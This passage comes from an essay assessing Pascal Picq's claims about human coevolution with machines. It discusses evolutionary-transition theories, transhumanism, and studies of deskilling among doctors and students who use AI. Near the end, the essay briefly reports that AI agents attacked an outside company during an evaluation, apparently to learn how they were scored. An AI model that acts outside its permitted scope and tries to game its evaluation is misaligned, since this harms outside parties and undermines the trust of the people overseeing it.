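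The main objection to their theory is that societies do not have offspring. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that a transition in individuality requires the new larger units to reproduce, so that selection can act on many parents and their descendants. Human societies mostly grow or persist. An empire that doubles in size has not reproduced, just as a tree is not fitter simply for having more cells. Individual people also still reproduce, whereas most cells in a body have given up reproduction. Someone could relax the requirement, but Nejad Kourki thinks the theory would then stop explaining anything, because reproduction is what allows complex adaptations to build up.

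This objection seems right, but it leaves some room for Picq, because Nejad Kourki accepts that human history may contain "major transitions" in a looser sense. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced that idea in 1995, included changes in how information is stored and passed on, such as the origin of language. Machines that write and select what people read could perhaps be another such change. Anyone arguing this would need to show that computers differ from writing and print in more than speed.

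The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that, as humans and AI come to depend on each other, the two could come to function as a single individual on which selection acts as a whole. They compare this to the origin of complex cells, when one microbe began living inside another and the two became inseparable.

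For that to happen, the combination of human and machine would have to reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested how. Suppose every child receives an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Children would then inherit a combination of genes and software, and families with a better combination might do better. This would require only a social rule about who gets which device, not a chip implanted in an embryo.

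Rainey (2026) notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that large language models persist and improve through retraining but do not have offspring. They may alter the conditions in which humans evolve without forming a new individual with them. Rainey considers two ways such an individual could form. AI systems could become independent lineages that enter partnerships with people, or parents could pass AI on to their children as a regular part of growing up. Parents already hand down devices and accounts, though so far this is ordinary cultural transmission. Businesses might make such a transition sooner than families. If an AI system held all of a firm's routines and knowledge, someone could copy the system and hire new staff around it, producing a daughter firm that resembled its parent.

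Rainey does not assume that humans would control the result. When the two ancient microbes merged, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans might end up in a role like the mitochondrion's. A merger of this kind would not necessarily produce a shared mind, either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to become a cognitive one as well.

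Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* presents it as a way to recognise such a transition, should one occur. The conditions are well defined, but so far no case meets them. Picq's third coevolution requires only that relations between humans, machines and other species change, so it is easier to believe, but it would not be an evolutionary transition.

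### The political objection

The Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre objects to describing the digital revolution as evolution. It made this objection in a review of Picq's 2017 book, *Who will take power?*, more than eight months before *Le Nouvel âge de l'humanité* appeared. The objection applies to both books because both present digital technology as the next step for humanity.

According to the group, "human evolution" is a misleading name for something that particular people chose. It blames a technocracy of scientists, engineers, managers and entrepreneurs, along with the financiers behind the machines. The group argues that calling their decisions evolution makes them seem natural and therefore beyond dispute. Everyone else can then only adapt, which the group considers a euphemism for submitting. It finds the same demand to submit in the roboticist Kevin Warwick's remark about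 the "chimpanzees of the future".

The passages the group quotes give it some support. Picq writes of a connected, globalised society "qui s'impose à nous" (which forces itself on us). He asks whether people should be anxious or glad about the upheavals and answers neither: "Il faut nous adapter" (we must adapt).

The objection fails as an argument about biology, because natural selection also acts in environments shaped by human decisions, including commercial ones. Farmers chose to keep cows, and human genes still changed. But the group is right about "adaptation". In biology, a population adapts when some of its members leave more descendants than others. This happens over generations, and nobody can be told to do it. When Picq tells readers that they must adapt, he means that they should learn new skills and change their habits. This may be good advice, but it does not follow from the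 theory of evolution. People who dislike a technology can also regulate it or refuse it.

Picq does not treat the outcome as fixed. In the 2017 book, he writes that humans are more than ever the actors in these upheavals, and he asks whether they can understand that their actions today limit what later generations can do. He worries about a split between elites and everyone else. In the Dassault Systèmes interview, he says that the threat "will not come from the machines but from how we interact with them". This answers the charge of fatalism fairly well, since someone who thought events were beyond human control would have no reason to say it.

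It does not answer the charge about power, because the word "we" groups together people with unequal control over the technology. An engineer who designs a news feed to hold people's attention and a teenager who cannot stop scrolling through it both interact with the machine, but only the engineer decided how it works. Rainey and Hochberg face the same difficulty but are a little more specific. According to the press release on their paper, carried by the German science news service idw, whether humans and AI merge will depend less on the technology than on societies, governments and institutions. Picq came closer to this in 2021, when he wanted residents and officials to reshape their cities together.

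Pièces et main d'œuvre would not accept that solution either. The group holds that people cannot run the internet or the railways by general assembly, and that large technical systems are authoritarian whoever owns them. It wants to destroy these systems rather than share them. Its view of technology weakens its own case, because if the machinery would dominate people under any owner, the choices of one class explain less than the group claims. Picq's belief that people can shape their relations with machines is more plausible. But in the interview and the passages the group quotes, he says a good deal about how to live with machines and almost nothing about how people might refuse them.

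## What intelligent machines do to the people who live with them

### The case for augmentation and its sceptics

Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, experimented with implants in his own arm. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Entretien avec Le Comptoir*, the newspaper *Libération* quoted him on 12 May 2002 as saying that people who decide to remain human and refuse to augment themselves will have a serious handicap and will form a subspecies, "the chimpanzees of the future".

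Picq repeated the remark to Dassault Systèmes without naming Warwick, and in his version the future chimpanzees are people who refuse to accept artificial intelligence. That is a different threat, because someone can turn down a brain implant and still use a chatbot all day. Picq replied that he doubted whether Warwick really understood how intelligent chimpanzees are.

Marc Roux's *Entre le désir d’améliorer l’homme et la peur de le perdre* (2017) sets out the milder case made by the Association Française Transhumaniste, the main transhumanist organisation in France. Roux's basic question is whether humans have a fixed essence or are always becoming something else. He argues that if they can now intervene in their own biological evolution, they have to take responsibility for it. He hopes people will live long, healthy lives, which would let them retrain and start new careers several times.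 He also hopes that biotechnology will reduce the physical and mental inequalities people are born with.

Roux's most ambitious hope is that neuroscience might let people adjust their aggression, desire to dominate and limited empathy, though he calls this a hypothesis that still needs checking. He says the human brain has not changed since *Homo sapiens* appeared some 200,000 years ago, and that these tendencies suited the Paleolithic better than they suit modern life. Picq also worries that *Homo sapiens* may be badly adapted to the world it has made, but he looks for the remedy in people's relationships rather than in their brains.

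Roux's programme leaves out much of what the public associates with transhumanism. He considers absolute immortality a religious idea and is sceptical about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. He thinks a mind on a computer might well be a different person from the one who died. He regards the Singularity, the supposed point at which progress in AI makes the future unimaginable, as something close to a religious belief about the end of the world. He wants far more safety testing before new products go on sale, and he accepts that in an unequal society the powerful will probably benefit first.

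Danièle Tritsch and Jean Mariani, two French brain researchers, deny in an article for CNRS Le Journal that the grander promises have any scientific basis. They accept that research on ageing is progressing and may give people a healthier old age, but say it is nowhere near letting anyone live for 300 years. Scientists have learned a great deal from fifty years of brain research, but it has produced few treatments. To copy a mind, engineers would need to know how the brain works and what makes each brain different, and biologists cannot yet explain how a brain becomes a particular self. Better computers would not remove that obstacle. Tritsch and Mariani suspect that the promises persist because they attract investment.

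This is convincing about immortality and about copying minds, where Roux largely agrees with them. But they go too far when they call all transhumanist predictions false, because they partly share his main hope, a longer healthy life. Their view that machines can outdo people only at certain tasks is out of date, since those tasks now include much of what professionals do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself. Doctors scored 74% without it and 76% when they could consult it.

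The sceptics' argument does not touch Picq's own fear, because people can become dependent on a machine that will never make anyone immortal.

### The "Planet of the Apes" syndrome

Picq's name for this danger comes from *La Planète des singes*, a 1963 novel by the French writer Pierre Boulle. Its hero lands on a planet where apes run a modern society and humans live like wild animals. He learns that humans once ruled there and trained apes as servants. The apes learned to do more and more while their masters grew too lazy to think, and eventually the apes took over with little resistance. In the 1968 American film, the cause is a war instead. In Picq's version, machines take the place of the apes.

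Picq warns that if machines replace people's physical and mental abilities, "we will end up being enslaved by them" and humanity's days will be numbered. But losing a skill does not by itself make anyone a slave. Most people in rich countries could not grow their own food, and this has not enslaved them. They do rely on farmers, shops and fuel suppliers, so the danger depends largely on who controls the machines and whether anyone can do without them. Experiments can show whether people lose abilities, but they provide much less evidence about enslavement.

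Picq's remedy is for people to "co-evolve intelligently" with machines and with animal intelligence, rather than to avoid machines. He speaks approvingly of companies where men and women have "augmented cognitive capacities", so his objection is to the transhumanist plan to build the technology into the body. He had already linked the understanding of animal and artificial minds in his 2017 book. In the interview he gives the example of Japan, where he says research on animal behaviour is more advanced than in France and people accept humanoid robots more readily.

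This idea is about attitudes, and Picq gives no example of a habit that would preserve a skill, so it is little help to someone deciding whether to let a chatbot write a report. Research on doctors and students since his interview is more specific.

### Doctors who worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera, mainly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It was active only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software was introduced. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma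 fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. If so, the doctors still knew what to look for but were paying less attention. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply letter with the same title, describe the change as a reallocation of skill, in which doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. They recommend regular sessions with the software off.

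The fall may also have had little to do with the software. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients. The four centres did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing a different mix of patients. The result held, however, after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

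One of the study's own figures also gives reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Although reliance on the software could explain why they did worse without it, it doesn't easily explain why they did no better with it than before they had it. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

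In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors wrote that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed trials to find out whether the effect was real.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after the software goes away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and adenomas are one kind.)

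| Doctors | Before | With AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start once the doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish effect is real, it may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it completely.

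The Norwegian trial is not a very strong test of dependence, however. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced ones were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group.

Some evidence even points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with such software did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. Sánchez seems right to conclude, about medicine as a whole, that reliance on AI may impair doctors' performance but that nobody yet knows by how much or for how long.

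### Students who practised with a chatbot

The evidence from education is stronger, because researchers there have been able to assign the AI at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics classes. It took place at a large school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions designed to protect learning, which included teacher-written hints to give instead of full solutions. A third group had no AI.

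While they had the chatbots, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When the researchers took the chatbots away, the pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The pupils who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch, getting through the exercises without doing the work the exercises were for. This differs slightly from Picq's syndrome, in which people lose abilities they already have. The pupils failed to acquire an ability because they practised less.

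A newer set of trials found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested 1,222 people on mathematics and reading in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In their first experiment, people who had solved fractions with GPT-5 got 57% of the final, unaided problems right, against 74% for people who had worked alone. But that comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who did badly in the practice round, which weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers.

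The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 667 new participants, using a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had used the AI also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that could easily be due to chance. So the evidence that AI lowers performance is stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up, at least for fractions.

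The results also varied with what people asked the AI for. In the repeat experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the people who had worked alone. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose how to use the AI. Nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right, and those who wanted quick answers may have cared less about the task to begin with.

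Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with ordinary AI tools. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half of the sessions allowed AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

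Contractor and Reyes think the AI saved these students some writing time, which they used to read and look things up. Again, the results depended on how students used the AI. Those who mostly asked for explanations tended to keep their gains. Those who had the AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but the improvement in their writing was gone a week later.

Participants in the two experiments also had different incentives. The undergraduates knew that they had to learn the subject, and their performance affected what they earned. The people solving fractions had no such reason to learn. It is plausible that AI helps people who want to learn and harms those who only want to finish, although neither experiment tested this directly. Contractor and Reyes warn against expecting the same gains in ordinary student life, where many people use AI to spend less time on their work. Students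 in their laboratory had little else to do with the time they saved on writing.

Most of this research measures effects over minutes or days. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of the trials, mentions one with a longer delay, in which Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when participants lost their AI assistant, and a modest benefit for the less educated, but it tested them immediately after the task.

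Picq's fear of dependence is therefore reasonable in a narrower form. People who let a chatbot do their exercises often learn less from them. The evidence that experienced adults lose skills they have mastered is much weaker. None of these studies comes close to showing that a whole population is losing its abilities.

### Whether the threat comes from the machines

Picq thinks the threat comes from how people interact with machines, not from the machines themselves. Several of these results support him. The same chatbot was more useful to students who wanted explanations than to those who wanted a finished essay. The doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored hardly any better than those who could not, even though GPT-4 alone did far better than either group, so access to a capable machine was clearly not enough.

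But the Turkish experiment shows that "how we interact" depends partly on the machine. The researchers removed most of the harm by giving one group's chatbot different instructions, without teaching the pupils better habits. Pupils with GPT Base could have asked only for hints, but that is hard to keep up when the chatbot will give the full answer on request. Liu and colleagues compare chatbots with a good mentor, who sometimes declines to help so that the student will learn. Commercial chatbots almost never do this. Their makers could change that, which would make Picq's advice to interact more intelligently easier to follow.

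A more serious problem with his claim is that intelligent machines can endanger people who don't use them, through what the machines do rather than through lost skills. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had attacked an outside company during an evaluation, apparently to find out how the evaluation scored them. The company had not become lazy or handed its thinking over to these agents.

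Picq could reply that human beings built the agents, set up the test and failed to contain them, and that all of this is interaction in a broad sense. That is true, but in that sense any harm a machine could do would count as a result of interaction, and the claim would rule nothing out. His "Planet of the Apes" syndrome needs a narrower sense, in which people harm themselves by relying too much on machines. In that sense, interaction is one source of danger and the behaviour of the machines is another. The two call for different remedies, since practising without AI can protect a student's skill but would not have protected that company.

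Picq gave part of a better answer in his own interview. He said that whether people accept artificial intelligence "boils down to what's actually going on in the machine", and he noted that a French government report had recommended opening the black box. That advice would make little sense if the machines themselves could not be a threat.
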